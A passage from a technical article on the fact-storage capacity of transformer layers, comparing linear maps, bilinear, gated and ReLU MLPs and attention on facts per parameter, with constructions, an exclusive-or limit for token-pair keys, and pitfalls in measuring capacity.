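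In both versions, A and G contain nothing about the facts, although they hold two thirds of the parameters. As with random ReLU features, this limits the layer to about 2m yes-or-no facts. The least-squares variant, which the paper calls data-dependent, adapts A and G as well:

1. Start from the random A and G and the Hebbian B.
2. Hold A and B fixed and choose the G that brings the outputs closest to the right values in squared error.
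3. Hold the new G and the same B fixed, and choose A in the same way.
4. Discard B and compute a whitened one from the new hidden units.

With two of the matrices fixed, the output is linear in the third, so steps 2 and 3 are ordinary regressions and the method needs no gradient descent. According to Garcia and colleagues, the resulting layer still needs several times as many parameters as a trained MLP. One likely reason is that the regressions, like the gated encoder, use fixed target vectors.

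### The ceiling on quadratic forms

How much any bilinear layer can store, with the best possible A, G and B, follows from elementary algebra that does not come from the paper. The jth output number of a bilinear layer without biases is

Σᵣ Bⱼᵣ⟨aᵣ, x⟩⟨gᵣ, x⟩ = xᵀQⱼx,

where Qⱼ is a symmetric d × d matrix. Such a function is called a quadratic form, and a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 independent entries, or 500,500 at d = 1,000. The whole layer is therefore a linear map from the 500,500 products of two input entries to the 1,000 outputs. It has at most d²(d + 1)/2 independent numbers, about 500 million, however many weights it stores.

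Once m reaches d(d + 1)/2, generic hidden units span all quadratic forms, so B can produce any output whose coordinates are quadratic forms in the input. Width beyond that point adds nothing, just as width beyond m = d adds nothing to a linear map. Because A and G are also adjustable, the layer might reach the ceiling at a smaller width, but counting weights shows that it needs at least 167,000 hidden units.

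For facts with one value per key, the square linear map reaches its limit when F log F is half the number of weights. Nobody has proved that the same rule holds for quadratic forms, but if it does, a bilinear layer with d = 1,000 could store up to about 15 million facts, compared with 46,500 for the linear map.

With only two values, a bilinear layer reaches its limit much sooner. Only the difference between the two scores matters, and it is a single quadratic form xᵀQx. Any symmetric Q is a sum of d terms λᵣuᵣuᵣᵀ, and each term needs only one hidden unit, so increasing the width beyond m = d adds no capacity. Cover's count applies with d(d + 1)/2 in place of d, so the layer can store half of all possible sets of F = d(d + 1) yes-or-no facts. For a million keys at d = 1,000, it can store about 84% of the possible fact sets with 1,000 hidden units and three million parameters. A gated layer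 needs the same number of parameters for a million yes-or-no facts. Doubling the gated layer's width lets it store two million facts, but a bilinear layer will almost always fail to store that many at any width.

| Layer | Width beyond which capacity stops growing | Independent numbers at that width | Yes-or-no facts at which half of all sets fit, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | d | d² | 2,000 |
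| Bilinear layer | at most d(d + 1)/2 | d²(d + 1)/2 | 1,001,000 |
| ReLU layer | none | no limit | grows with m |
| Gated layer, Swish | none | no limit | grows with m |

The two layers without a ceiling can store any number of facts at fixed d if they are wide enough and their weights are precise enough. Nichani and colleagues found experimentally that the capacity of trained ReLU layers grew in proportion to md, up to a logarithmic factor. Polynomial activations raise the ceiling but don't remove it. If the gate is a polynomial of degree q, every output is a polynomial of degree q + 1 in the input, and the layer has on the order of d^(q+2) independent weights.

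In a transformer of ordinary shape, the ceiling matters mainly for facts with few values. With V values, V − 1 quadratic forms decide every answer, so capacity stops growing at a width of (V − 1)d or earlier. For d = 1,000, that limit is 1,000 units for yes-or-no facts and 199,000 for facts whose value is one of 200 countries. Facts with one value per key could use 500,500 units. A bilinear layer with as many parameters as a ReLU layer of width 4d has m = 2,667 units, which is more than yes-or-no facts can use but far fewer than facts with one value per key could use.

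### Keys and their opposites

In a bilinear layer without biases, multiplying the input by any nonzero number c multiplies all the scores by c². Any two nonzero keys on the same line through the origin therefore decode to the same value, whatever the weights. A key and its opposite are the case c = −1, where the outputs are identical because c² = 1.

A bilinear layer returns the same output for a key and its exact opposite. This hardly affects random keys, because exact opposites don't occur among them, but it can affect structured keys. The six two-hot keys in three dimensions form three pairs of opposites, such as (1, −1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0). The gated encoder returned a different number for each key, but a bilinear layer can return at most three different numbers.

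Adding a bias to each factor breaks the symmetry by giving the hidden units linear and constant terms as well as products. At d = 1,000, this raises the number of independent functions from 500,500 to 501,501. It helps little with the 999,000 two-hot keys of this size, because the products supply 499,500 independent functions on these keys, one for each pair of opposite keys, and the biases add only 999 more.

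## Storing facts whose key is a pair of tokens

So far each fact has had its own key, usually a random vector unrelated to the others. Many facts in a language model depend on two tokens, such as "France" and "capital". Attention brings both token vectors to one position, and in the simplest case the MLP receives their sum. The key for France's capital then shares one token vector with the key for France's currency and the other with the key for Japan's capital. This overlap puts a limit on linear maps that increasing d cannot remove.

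### Four facts that defeat every linear map

If the key is s + r, where s is the vector of a subject and r that of a relation, the score of a value v is

⟨v, W(s + r)⟩ = ⟨v, Ws⟩ + ⟨v, Wr⟩.

Each token contributes its own amount to the score, whatever the other token is.

*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its task with a few invented people. Among them, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. To recall these facts, a linear map W must score Boston above New York for (Jack, born) and (Alice, worked), and below it for (Jack, worked) and (Alice, born). Under W, Boston's score minus New York's is the sum of one contribution from the person and one from the relation. The differences for the first two pairs therefore add up to the same total as those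 for the last two, because each total includes Jack, Alice, born and worked once. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, so no such W exists. This is the exclusive-or pattern, in which the answer depends on the combination of the tokens and on neither alone.

A linear map can send four independent random keys to any four outputs once d is at least 4. But when each key is the sum of two token vectors, the keys satisfy (Jack + born) + (Alice + worked) = (Jack + worked) + (Alice + born), even if the four token vectors are orthogonal and d is a billion. A linear map's outputs must then satisfy the same equation.

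Large sets of random facts contain many of these exclusive-or patterns, because the expected number grows with the fourth power of the number of facts, F. With 32 possible tokens in each position (1,024 pairs) and 16 possible answers, the expected number is 0.08 among 100 random facts, 1.5 among 208 and 21 among 400.

With 10,000 subjects and 100 relations, the million possible keys span at most 10,099 dimensions, however large d is. By Cover's count, a linear map can therefore store at most half of the ways to assign yes-or-no answers to any 20,198 of these keys.

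A linear map with one ReLU unit can store the four facts, and so can a single product. Let the four token vectors be the coordinate directions, so that x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ stand for Jack, Alice, born and worked. The linear part is ℓ = −x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃.

| Key | ℓ | max(0, x₃ − x₂) | ℓ + 4 max(0, x₃ − x₂) | (x₁ − x₂)(x₃ − x₄) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, born | −3 | 1 | **1** | **1** |
| Alice, worked | 1 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
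| Jack, worked | −1 | 0 | **−1** | **−1** |
| Alice, born | −1 | 0 | **−1** | **−1** |

The layer answers all four questions correctly if it multiplies either of the last two columns by the difference between the vectors for Boston and New York. The ReLU unit is active only for (Jack, born), the one key that ℓ gets wrong. A ReLU layer can compute ℓ with two more units, as max(0, ℓ) − max(0, −ℓ).

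Pair keys also violate the assumption, used by the slab networks for ReLU layers, that no hyperplane contains more than d keys. At d = 1,000, there is a direction u whose inner product is the same for each of 500 subject vectors, and also the same for each of 500 relation vectors. All 250,000 sums of one subject vector and one relation vector then lie on one hyperplane.

### Subjects, relations and separate answer sets

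A linear map can store pair facts if no two relations share an answer. The subject can add 1 to the score of each of its answers, and the relation can add 1 to the score of each of its answers. The right answer then gets 2 and every other answer gets at most 1. This fails in the example of Jack and Alice, because both relations have the same two cities as answers.

Nichani and colleagues assume separate answer sets and prove two theorems about a transformer with one attention layer. There are S subjects, R relations and at most D answers per relation, so F = SR. The input hides the subject and the relation among unrelated noise tokens. An attention head gives each token in the input a weight, multiplies the token vectors by a matrix and adds up the weighted results. The layer has H heads, each of which works in d_h dimensions, for a total of 4Hd_h·d weights. All token vectors are random and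 fixed. Up to logarithmic factors, these conditions are sufficient for perfect accuracy:

| Condition | Attention alone | Attention and MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension d | at least R and at least D | a power of log F |
| Attention size Hd_h | at least S + R | at least S + R |
| MLP width m | no MLP | at least the number of facts that share any one answer |
| Product md | no MLP | at least SR |

In the version without an MLP, the heads divide up the subjects and relations, and each head attends only to its own share. The head's output matrix is a Hebbian memory that maps a token to the sum of all answers that go with it, as in the scoring rule above. This sum contains R answers for a subject and up to D for a relation, and d must be large enough to keep these answers distinguishable. A head can handle about d_h tokens, so Hd_h must be at least S + R.

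In the version with an MLP, the heads only pick out the two tokens and pass on s + r. The MLP then stores the pairs with the NTK construction, which requires md to be about SR, as for any other SR keys. The activation must be a polynomial of high enough degree, as in the theorem for random keys, but the condition on m is new. This is probably because, with separate answer sets, facts with the same answer always share a relation, so their keys overlap strongly and the errors they cause all favour the same answer.

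Ignoring constants and logarithms, storing a million facts about 10,000 subjects and 100 relations, with 100 possible answers per relation, takes attention alone d = 100 and Hd_h = 10,100, or about four million weights. If each relation has 10,000 answers, one per subject, d has to rise to 10,000 and the number of weights to about 400 million. With an MLP of width m = 20,000, d = 50 is enough in both cases. The MLP has two million weights, and the attention layer has another two million because it still has to recognise every subject.

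The separate answer sets also reduce how much a model has to store. A relation narrows the choice to D answers, so each fact takes about log₂ D bits, plus a smaller amount to record which answers belong to which relation. In the example with 100 answers per relation, log₂ D is 6.6 bits, half of what is needed to pick one of all 10,000 answers.

When Nichani and colleagues trained such transformers with D = 8 and S = R, the number of facts stored at 99% accuracy grew linearly with the total number of attention and MLP weights, across many model shapes. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, accuracy stayed near 100% when MLP weights were exchanged for attention weights, as long as the attention layer was not too small.

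### Orthogonal token vectors

Huang and colleagues needed a simple MLP as a fixed memory for their study, one that stores pair facts even when relations share answers. All their token vectors are orthogonal, the activation is z², and each relation matches every subject with a different answer. The width is 3SV, where V is the number of answers. For every subject s and answer a, one hidden unit takes the inner product of the input with the sum of s and all the relations that link s to a. It squares this inner product, multiplies a by the result, and adds that to the output.

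For the key s + r, the unit for s and the right answer matches both tokens, so it outputs 2² = 4. For a wrong answer a, the unit for s and a matches only s, and the unit for a and the subject that r links to a matches only r. Each outputs 1, so the wrong answer scores 2. Without the square, the right answer would also score 2 and tie with the wrong answers. The remaining two thirds of the units handle the reverse questions, where the model has to find the relation or the subject from the other two tokens.

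With orthogonal vectors, this construction needs a very large number of weights, because d must be at least S + R + V. The layer has 2md = 6SVd weights for SR facts, or more than 6V per fact. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and 10 relations, it needs a width of three million to store 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues point out that with non-orthogonal vectors, the number of weights can be nearly linear in SR.

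### An experiment with random token pairs

In 2026, two researchers measured how many pair facts a small trained network can learn and which parts of the network matter. They picked F pairs at random from all possible pairs of input tokens and divided them randomly among the output labels, as evenly as possible, so the facts had no pattern that the network could use instead of memorizing them.

The full model was a transformer with one attention head and one MLP. It had residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and normalisation steps, which rescale a vector to a standard length. The researchers trained every combination of these parts at d = 16, with 32 possible tokens in each position and so 1,024 possible facts. They combined the two token vectors with learned attention, with attention that weights both tokens equally, or without attention, by giving each position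 its own table of token vectors and adding the two entries. For each version they searched for the largest F at which at least one of 11 training runs got every fact right, and they repeated each search four times.

| Change to the network | Additional facts learned |
|---|---|
| Adding an MLP | 60% to 373% |
| Adding normalisation, without an MLP | 79% to 174% |
| Adding normalisation, with an MLP | 2.2% to 42% |
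| Adding a residual connection around the MLP | −0.7% to 34% |
| Adding biases to the MLP | −5.1% to 22% |
| Replacing ReLU with GELU, a smooth relative | −0.2% to 13% |

Each range covers the different settings of the other parts. One combination did far worse than the rest, and the comparisons leave it out.

Without an MLP or normalisation, and with equal attention or separate token tables, the network's scores are sums of one term per token, and it learned exactly 208 facts in all four searches. By the estimate above, about 1.5 exclusive-or patterns should occur among that many facts if there are 16 labels, so this additive limit seems to come from the facts rather than from luck in training. Adding an MLP to these networks had the largest effect, raising the number nearly fivefold, close to the 1,024 facts available. Where a network learned all 1,024, the experiment understates what the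 added part contributed.

The researchers then increased the size of two versions, a full transformer with GELU and a stripped-down model with only token tables, ReLU units and an output matrix. Both learned similar numbers of facts, which grew roughly with the square of d. For the stripped-down model, the fitted exponent was 2.04 when every answer had to be right and 1.97 when 90% had to be right. The vocabulary and the hidden width grew along with d, so the number of weights also grew as d². The counting limit suggests this near-quadratic growth, apart from a logarithmic factor for the size of the label list. A linear map's capacity also grows roughly as d², so the growth does not by itself show that the nonlinearity helps. In this experiment, the MLP changes how many facts fit at a given size.

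### Writing the weights by hand

The researchers also tried to match the trained networks using weights constructed by a simple procedure. In the simplified version, each token adds a fixed number to the input of each ReLU unit, and each label's score is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, with separate weights for each label. Their scheme identifies a label by which units output zero.

Each label gets a set of hidden units, and the sets overlap because there are too few units for every label to have its own. For every fact with a given label, the token weights keep the inputs to all of that label's units at or below zero, so ReLU outputs exactly zero for each of them. Each label puts the same negative weight on all of its units, so the right label scores exactly 0 and any label with an active unit scores less.

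Suppose Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York and worked in Boston. The layer uses two units for Boston. The first has weights of −1 for Jack, +1 for Alice, +1 for born and −1 for worked. Its input is 0 for both Boston facts, −2 for (Jack, worked) and 2 for (Alice, born), so it rules out Boston as Alice's birthplace. The second has the opposite weights and rules out Boston as Jack's workplace. New York has two similar units. One unit per label could not separate the two cities, because its input is the sum of a person weight and a relation weight, which cannot be positive for both New York facts while staying at or below zero for both Boston facts.

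For larger fact sets, the procedure treats each hidden unit separately:

1. List all facts whose label uses the unit.
2. Give a weight of −1 to the tokens that appear most often in the first position of these facts, and do the same for the second position.
3. If a listed fact contains no token with weight −1, set both of its tokens to 0.
4. Give all remaining tokens +1, so that the unit is active for as many other facts as possible.

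No listed fact can activate the unit, because a −1 outweighs or cancels the other token's weight. The scheme fails when all of a wrong label's units are also inactive, because the labels then tie. A search over the number of units per label and the share of tokens that get −1 finds the best compromise.

When 90% of the answers had to be right, the handwritten networks stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks of the same size, but the number grew at nearly the same rate, with an exponent of 1.93. When every answer had to be right, the gap reached about 27 times and widened with model size. Keeping the handwritten token weights and training only the output weights reduced the gap to about 3.5 times under both criteria. Random token weights with trained output weights did clearly worse, so the procedure for the token weights captures something useful. Still, the trained networks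 seem to work differently, since they appear to mark a label by which units are active, and their weights are spread over many values instead of three.

The gap between handwritten and trained networks may close. In the two researchers' preliminary results, Dugan and colleagues' gated encoder, adapted to token pairs, performs better than both the handwritten and the half-trained networks but much worse than fully trained ones. One of the researchers later reported that AI agents had found handwritten weights that perform about as well as trained ones, though he was still checking them.

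In *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*, a smaller experiment, Boris the Brave (2025) trained a simple model on a table of random bits. This trained model also stored more than his best construction, learning about 2 bits per parameter compared with 1.58, the amount a weight with three possible values can hold.

### One selector unit per token

A much more efficient construction is possible if the hidden layer has one more unit than there are possible tokens in each position. Each possible first token has its own selector unit and sends a large negative number to all the other selectors, so only one can be active. The labels are numbered from 1, and the second token sends each selector the label number for its pairing with that selector's token. If the label is 5, the selected unit outputs 5 and the other selectors output 0.

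The extra unit always outputs 1 and supplies the constant term in each label's score. Label c gets the score ch − c²/2, where h is the output of the selected unit. For h = 5, labels 4, 5 and 6 score 12, 12.5 and 12, so the correct label, 5, scores highest. With n tokens in each position, this network can store any assignment of labels to the n² pairs. It uses 2n(n + 1) weights before the ReLU, or about two per fact, plus n + 1 output weights per label.

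The method resembles the gated encoder for two-hot keys. It fails once the vocabulary is larger than the hidden layer, as it usually is in a language model and was in the scaling experiment. It is also fragile, because a change of more than half a step in one unit's output gives a different label. The researchers doubt that a network would learn it in training.

### Capacity or training difficulty

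Every number for a trained network is the most facts the optimiser managed to fit, which can be far below the capacity. Learned attention can give both tokens equal weight, so it can store at least as many facts as attention fixed at equal weights. But in the experiment it learned fewer whenever the network had an MLP or normalisation, and its results varied much more between runs. That deficit must come from training, and so must the deficit in the cases where biases reduced the number of facts, because a network can set its biases to zero.

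The combination that did far worse than the rest had ReLU units and normalisation but no biases and no residual connection around the MLP. In a later rerun without attention, it learned 504 facts, compared with 832 when normalisation was off. Normalisation multiplies a vector by a positive number. ReLU units without biases pass this factor through unchanged, so it scales all scores equally and never changes the answer. The rerun confirmed this, because weights that stored 672 facts in a network without normalisation still got all 672 right when copied into one with it. One possible cause of the lower count in training is that a fact for which every hidden unit outputs zero gives the weights no gradient. Adding a bias to the MLP's output raised the number of facts learned to 1,024. The original researchers suspect that other effects of normalisation may also come from training.

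Training can also look finished before a network has stored anything about the subjects. Nichani and colleagues trained a simplified attention model with 16 subjects, 4 relations and 8 answers per relation. The loss first fell from log 32 to log 8 and plateaued there, because the model had learned which answers go with each relation but was ignoring the subject and guessing at random among the relation's 8 answers. The loss later fell to zero. If the run had been stopped on the plateau, the model could have seemed to lack the capacity to store the facts when it only needed more training.

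The additive limit follows from algebra, so training cannot overcome it. The MLP's advantage over a purely additive network is therefore at least partly a gain in capacity, but its size, 60% to 373%, also depends on how well each version trains.

### When the token vectors hold the facts

Unlike random token vectors, trained ones can contain facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, prove that a transformer with one attention layer can store all SR facts with d = 6R log S + 1, even when all relations share the same answers. Each subject's vector consists of R blocks, one per relation, and each block contains the code of the answer for that relation. A ReLU network with two hidden layers and width of order R log S uses the relation token to select which block to pass on.

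The facts are then stored in the table of token vectors, which has about 6 log S numbers per fact, and the MLP only selects among them. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, freezing its MLP and replacing the subject vectors with ones built for a new set of facts. The frozen MLP worked for the new facts without further training. For separate answer sets, they reduce the number of MLP weights from roughly the number of facts to order log S.

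Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) find a similar pattern in training in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* They searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that learns random subject–relation facts perfectly, for 11 fact sets with 45 to 49,920 facts. The required d grew only logarithmically with F, and their statistical test rejected a power law. They tuned the training settings for each fact set and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. They attribute the linear growth in earlier studies to shorter training and less tuning.

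This is far slower than the growth in the token-pair experiment, where storing four times as many facts took about twice the dimension. The difference comes from the size of the token table. Basareh and colleagues report the attention and MLP weights, 12d² + 15d in a one-layer model, separately from this table. In their data the number of tokens grows with the number of facts, so the table has on the order of F log F entries. That is enough to satisfy the counting limit, whereas the 12d² + 15d weights alone would fall short as F grew if d grew only with log F. In the token-pair experiment the vocabulary grew only in proportion to d, so the whole network had about d² weights. Therefore, even if a transformer stores a number of facts exponential in its width, we can't infer from this how many facts its MLP holds.

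## Measuring facts per parameter across layer types

Facts per parameter is the number of facts stored divided by the number of parameters, and both counts depend on several choices by the experimenter. One is whether to include the table of token vectors in the parameter count. Others are less obvious but can also change which type of layer looks better.

### A procedure for comparing layers

1. Draw the key and value vectors at random from the unit sphere, assign the values to the keys at random, and keep the vectors fixed during training.
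2. Count the layer's own weights but not the vectors. Use a single d × d matrix as the linear baseline.
3. Count a fact set as stored only if the layer gets every answer right, and record the result for a 99% bar as well.
4. Use binary search to find the largest F that a layer of given size stores, or the smallest layer that stores a given F.
5. Repeat the search with new vectors, new facts and new starting weights.
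6. Vary F, d and m separately, and plot the number of parameters against F log V (F log F if every key has its own value).

Dugan and colleagues assign values to keys at random because they use the same vectors for both, as many language models do. Pairing key i with value i, as Nichani and colleagues do, would then map each vector to itself and leave nothing to memorise. That pairing is harmless when keys and values are independent.

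The choice of which weights to count can decide a comparison by itself. A factored linear map of width 4d is too weak a baseline, because most of its weights add no capacity. It is harder to decide whether to count the random matrices in closed-form layers, such as A and G in the bilinear memory, because a computer can regenerate them from a short seed. By the earlier estimate, the bilinear memory needs 276 parameters per fact for 100,000 facts at d = 1,000. Without A and G it needs 92, the same as a Hebbian matrix storing that many facts. In a trained layer all the weights count, because training changes all of them.

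Requiring 99% of answers to be right, instead of all of them, raises the measured capacity of some layers more than others. For a Hebbian matrix at d = 1,000, the Gaussian estimate rises from about 13,200 facts to about 21,700. The best possible matrix gains less because the low scores that cause the Hebbian errors are already higher in it, so its lead over the Hebbian matrix shrinks from a factor of 3.5 to a little over 2.

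The measured capacity of a layer depends on which training run is reported. Dugan and colleagues take the lowest accuracy over several seeds when they test an MLP on its own, but the highest of four when they test it inside a transformer. The worst run shows what size trains reliably, while the best run gives a closer estimate of capacity. If two types of layer have the same capacity but one varies more between runs, the more variable type will look better when best runs are compared and worse when worst runs are compared.

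The number of facts stored in the best training run is only a lower bound on a layer's capacity. The bound is tighter for a linear map than for an MLP, because fitting a linear map is a convex problem. So if a trained MLP stores as many facts as a trained linear map with the same number of weights, its capacity is probably at least as large. If it stores fewer, the cause may be the training rather than a lower capacity.

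The choice of axes matters because facts per parameter falls as a layer grows, even when the layer stores the same number of bits per weight. The limiting formula for linear maps gives 0.0465 facts per weight at d = 1,000 and 0.0415 at d = 2,000, although the matrix holds 0.72 bits per weight in both cases. Comparing a small linear map with a large MLP would therefore favour the linear map.

A straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence for growth in proportion to F log F. Between 512 and 16,384 facts, the average slope is 1 for F, 1.13 for F log F and 1.25 for F log² F, and noise in the training runs can easily hide such differences. It also helps to raise F while holding d fixed, because Dugan and colleagues found that the NTK construction's parameter count then grows much faster than that of trained MLPs. An experiment that raised d along with F, and kept F/d² low, could miss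 this.

The ratio of two layers' parameters at equal numbers of facts can differ from the ratio of their facts at equal numbers of parameters. Suppose one layer's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of facts F, and another's in proportion to F². If the second needs 100 times as many parameters to store the same facts, then with only as many parameters as the first, it stores a tenth as many facts. The ratios between closed-form and trained layers below all compare parameters at equal numbers of facts.

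### Trained linear maps and trained ReLU layers

Nichani and colleagues trained both types of layer on the same kind of task. They fixed the layer's size, drew random key and value vectors, and minimised cross-entropy. They then used binary search to find the largest F for which the layer reached 99% accuracy. For the ReLU layers, they trained with Adam for 16,384 steps, took the highest accuracy reached during the run, and repeated the experiment with five seeds.

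The linear map stored F facts when d² was proportional to F log F, and the ReLU layer did so when md was proportional to F log F. Both therefore follow the counting limit up to a constant factor.

These results do not establish a constant-factor difference in facts per weight between the two layers. Suppose the linear map needs d² = aF log F and the ReLU layer needs md = bF log F. The ReLU layer has 2md weights, so it stores more facts per weight only if 2b is less than a. Nichani and colleagues state the proportionalities without giving values for a or b. Comparing the slopes a and b directly would make the ReLU layer look twice as efficient as it is, because md counts only half its weights.

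The constant for the linear map also changes with size. It approaches 2 as the map grows, but the conjectured correction for finite sizes gives about 1.24 at 4,096 facts and 1.35 at 66,700. A slope fitted to small linear maps can therefore differ from one fitted to larger ReLU layers even if the two layer types are equally efficient.

A ReLU layer can always reproduce a linear map, because max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. Doing so takes 2d hidden units and 4d² weights, four times as many weights as the matrix itself, so this construction guarantees a ReLU layer at least a quarter of the linear map's facts per weight. Storing more facts per weight than that requires using the nonlinearity in some other way.

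In a second experiment, Nichani and colleagues gave the ReLU layer only 32 possible values, assigning key i the value i mod 32. The number of facts stored then grew in proportion to md, without the logarithm, as expected when every fact carries five bits. They did not train linear maps on these facts, although the two types of layer should differ most on them. A linear map's answers here depend on only 31d numbers computed from its weights. At d = 128 that is 3,968 numbers, compared with 16,384 weights in the matrix, and this fraction halves each time d doubles.

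The choice between nonlinearities seems to matter less. Dugan and colleagues trained gated and ReLU MLPs to store between 256 and 16,384 facts at d = 128, and tested them inside a one-layer transformer with a 99% threshold. The two types needed almost the same minimum number of parameters to reach it. They conclude that storage inside a transformer depends on the number of parameters and not on the MLP architecture. They did not test a linear map, which by the conjectured formula could store only about 1,800 of these facts at d = 128.

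### Closed-form layers and trained MLPs

Experiments comparing closed-form layers with trained MLPs give the following ratios. The first two rows come from Dugan and colleagues and the others from *MLPs are Hebbians*.

| Layer | Parameters compared with the NTK construction | Parameters compared with a trained MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Gated encoder and decoder, closed form | 5 to 150 times fewer | about 20 times more |
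| Gated encoder and decoder, trained separately | not reported | about 4 times more |
| Least-squares bilinear layer | 10 to 104 times fewer | 6 to 10 times more |
| Least-squares bilinear layer, clustered vectors | not reported | 4 to 8 times more |
| Least-squares bilinear layer inside a transformer | 15 to 63 times fewer | at most 3 times more |

To test layers on their own, both groups drew vectors from the unit sphere, gave every key its own value and searched for the smallest layer that got every answer right. Dugan and colleagues used d = 32, 64 and 128. *MLPs are Hebbians* used d = 64, 90 and 128, with F between d²/32 and d².

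The ratios against the NTK construction vary widely because its parameter count rises so quickly as more facts share the same d. The largest ratios probably come from the settings with the most facts for their d, and adding more facts at the same d would give larger ones. The ratios against trained MLPs vary much less because the parameter count of the newer closed-form layers grows at nearly the same rate as that of trained MLPs.

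The two groups also used different baselines. Dugan and colleagues trained gated MLPs with Swish for up to 20,000 steps, whereas *MLPs are Hebbians* trained bilinear MLPs for 10,000 steps. Dugan and colleagues used Swish gates in their NTK layers, while *MLPs are Hebbians* used ReLU gates. Dugan and colleagues also used the same vectors as keys and values, which the NTK theorem doesn't cover. Dividing 20 by 6 to 10 suggests that the least-squares layer is two or three times smaller than the gated construction, but this is only a guess because the baselines differ so much.

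To find where the gated construction loses its factor of 20, Dugan and colleagues replaced its encoder and decoder with trained ones, first separately and then together. A trained encoder raised the number of facts stored about threefold, a trained decoder about fourfold, and the two together about eightfold. An eightfold gain would reduce a gap of 20 to 2.5, not to the reported 4, so these approximate figures are not fully consistent.

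The remaining factor of 4 may overstate how many extra parameters a layer needs when it is split into an encoder and a decoder. Dugan and colleagues trained each part for only 1,000 steps. They also chose the shortest code that worked and then looked for the narrowest encoder that could produce it. A slightly longer code might have allowed a much narrower encoder and a smaller layer overall.

To test clustered vectors, the experimenters stretched all keys and values along one common direction. Every type of layer then needed more parameters. *MLPs are Hebbians* describes the least-squares layer's gap as the same for clustered and evenly spread vectors. However, it reports a gap of 4 to 8 for clustered vectors and 6 to 10 for evenly spread ones, which suggests that these ratios are approximate.

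The factor of 20 allows a rough estimate of whether a trained MLP stores more facts per parameter than the best linear map. For 4,096 facts at d = 128, the default ratio of F to d² in Dugan and colleagues' experiments, the closed-form gated layer needs codes of about 4 log₂ 4,096 = 48 numbers. That comes to 98 to 144 parameters per fact, depending on how the layer stores B. Dividing by 20 gives five to seven parameters per fact for the trained MLP. Under the conjectured formula, the linear map needs about ten weights per fact, and it would need d = 205 to store all 4,096 facts.

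By these numbers, the nonlinearity saves up to half of the parameters. But the estimate multiplies two approximations, and a twofold error in either would remove the saving. Training a linear map at d = 205 and a gated MLP at d = 128 on the same number of facts, and judging both by the same standard, would test this directly.

### Layers inside a transformer

An MLP in a transformer receives its keys from an attention layer, which reproduces them only approximately. Both groups measured storage under these conditions with a recall task, in which the model sees one key among filler tokens and has to output its value. They built or trained an MLP to store a set of facts, froze it, and then trained the attention layer around it.

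The attention layer can memorise some of the facts in its own weights. To exclude this effect, Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP with one that stored a different fact set and tested the transformer without further training. They call the resulting accuracy fact-adaptive accuracy. They had to simplify the transformer to make the swap work, for example by removing residual connections and fixing two of the attention layer's matrices to the identity.

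The ratios of 15 to 63 and at most 3 come from this test with d = 128, between 64 and 8,192 facts, and a required accuracy of 100%. *MLPs are Hebbians* also reports a looser test, in which the transformer had to reach only 99% on the facts it was trained with. With the same number of MLP parameters, transformers stored two to eight times more facts under the looser test. The NTK construction's unfavourable growth at fixed d also disappeared, because the attention layer was storing facts that the MLP could not. An experimenter using only the looser test would have concluded that the NTK construction scales as well as the others.

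The gap to trained MLPs is smaller inside a transformer, probably because trained MLPs also need extra width there. An MLP can decode every exact key correctly with a margin close to zero, but slightly inexact keys then cause errors. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, trained MLPs with d = 128 and 2,048 facts reached full accuracy on their own at widths where the whole transformer still made mistakes. The transformer reached full accuracy only when the smallest margin was clearly above zero.

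The training loss also affects how many of an MLP's stored facts a transformer can use. For 16,384 facts about books and their authors, an MLP trained with cross-entropy got every answer right on its own, but the transformer around it reached only about 90% accuracy. With an MLP of the same number of parameters trained to reproduce the value vectors, the transformer reached 99.8%. A capacity measured with exact keys and cross-entropy can therefore be higher than the number of facts the layer can supply inside a transformer.

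The factor of 3 is less certain because the experimenters ran one seed and their binary search located the width only to within 16 units. For small fact sets, the search could return the same width for a layer that needs 5 units and one that needs 15.

*MLPs are Hebbians* also proves that a one-layer transformer can store F facts with on the order of F log F MLP parameters. The proof uses a bilinear MLP, which has on the order of md parameters. It requires the smallest margin to stay above a constant and the attention layer's output to stay close enough to the right key. In experiments on transformers with a trained attention layer, the number of MLP parameters needed grew with F as predicted, for both trained MLPs and the bilinear constructions.

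Another experiment replaced the random vectors with ones recorded in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Each key was an input to the model's MLP, and its value was the MLP's output for that input. For 512 to 16,384 facts and a 98% accuracy threshold, the number of parameters the whitened bilinear memory needed again grew roughly as F log F, where F is the number of facts.

This result supports the scaling law for realistic vectors, but it does not show that the nonlinearity is useful. A linear map could store about 48,600 facts if the 1,024-dimensional vectors were random, which is three times the largest number tested. The pairs are also not arbitrary, because Qwen's MLP computed every value from its key, so a layer might need fewer parameters to store them than to store random pairs.

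### When training can change the vectors

So far the keys and values have been fixed. If training can change the key vectors, it can store the facts there. With one token per key, training could set each key equal to its value. The identity matrix, or a residual connection, would then return the right value for every key, and the MLP would not have to store anything. At d = 1,000 this takes 1,000 numbers per fact, all in the token table, which many experiments leave out of the parameter count.

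Nichani and colleagues asked whether well-chosen non-random vectors could make fact storage more efficient. The transformer that Ravfogel and colleagues constructed partly answers this question. Its subject vectors hold the facts, so the number of facts per MLP weight can rise without limit as the number of subjects grows.

The counting limit is the most facts an MLP's weights can store. If an experimenter finds more facts than that, some of them must be stored elsewhere, but a result below the limit doesn't prove that the facts are in the MLP.

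Two swaps can show whether the facts are in the MLP or in the vectors. If an experimenter replaces only the MLP and the transformer gives the new answers, as in the test of fact-adaptive accuracy, the facts were in the MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues instead kept the MLP and changed the vectors. In that test, new answers would mean that the facts were in the vectors. A model may also divide the facts between the two, and then neither swap works completely.

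With learned vectors, the largest F therefore depends on both the layer and the token table, so the parameter count has to include both.

### Bits per parameter in whole language models

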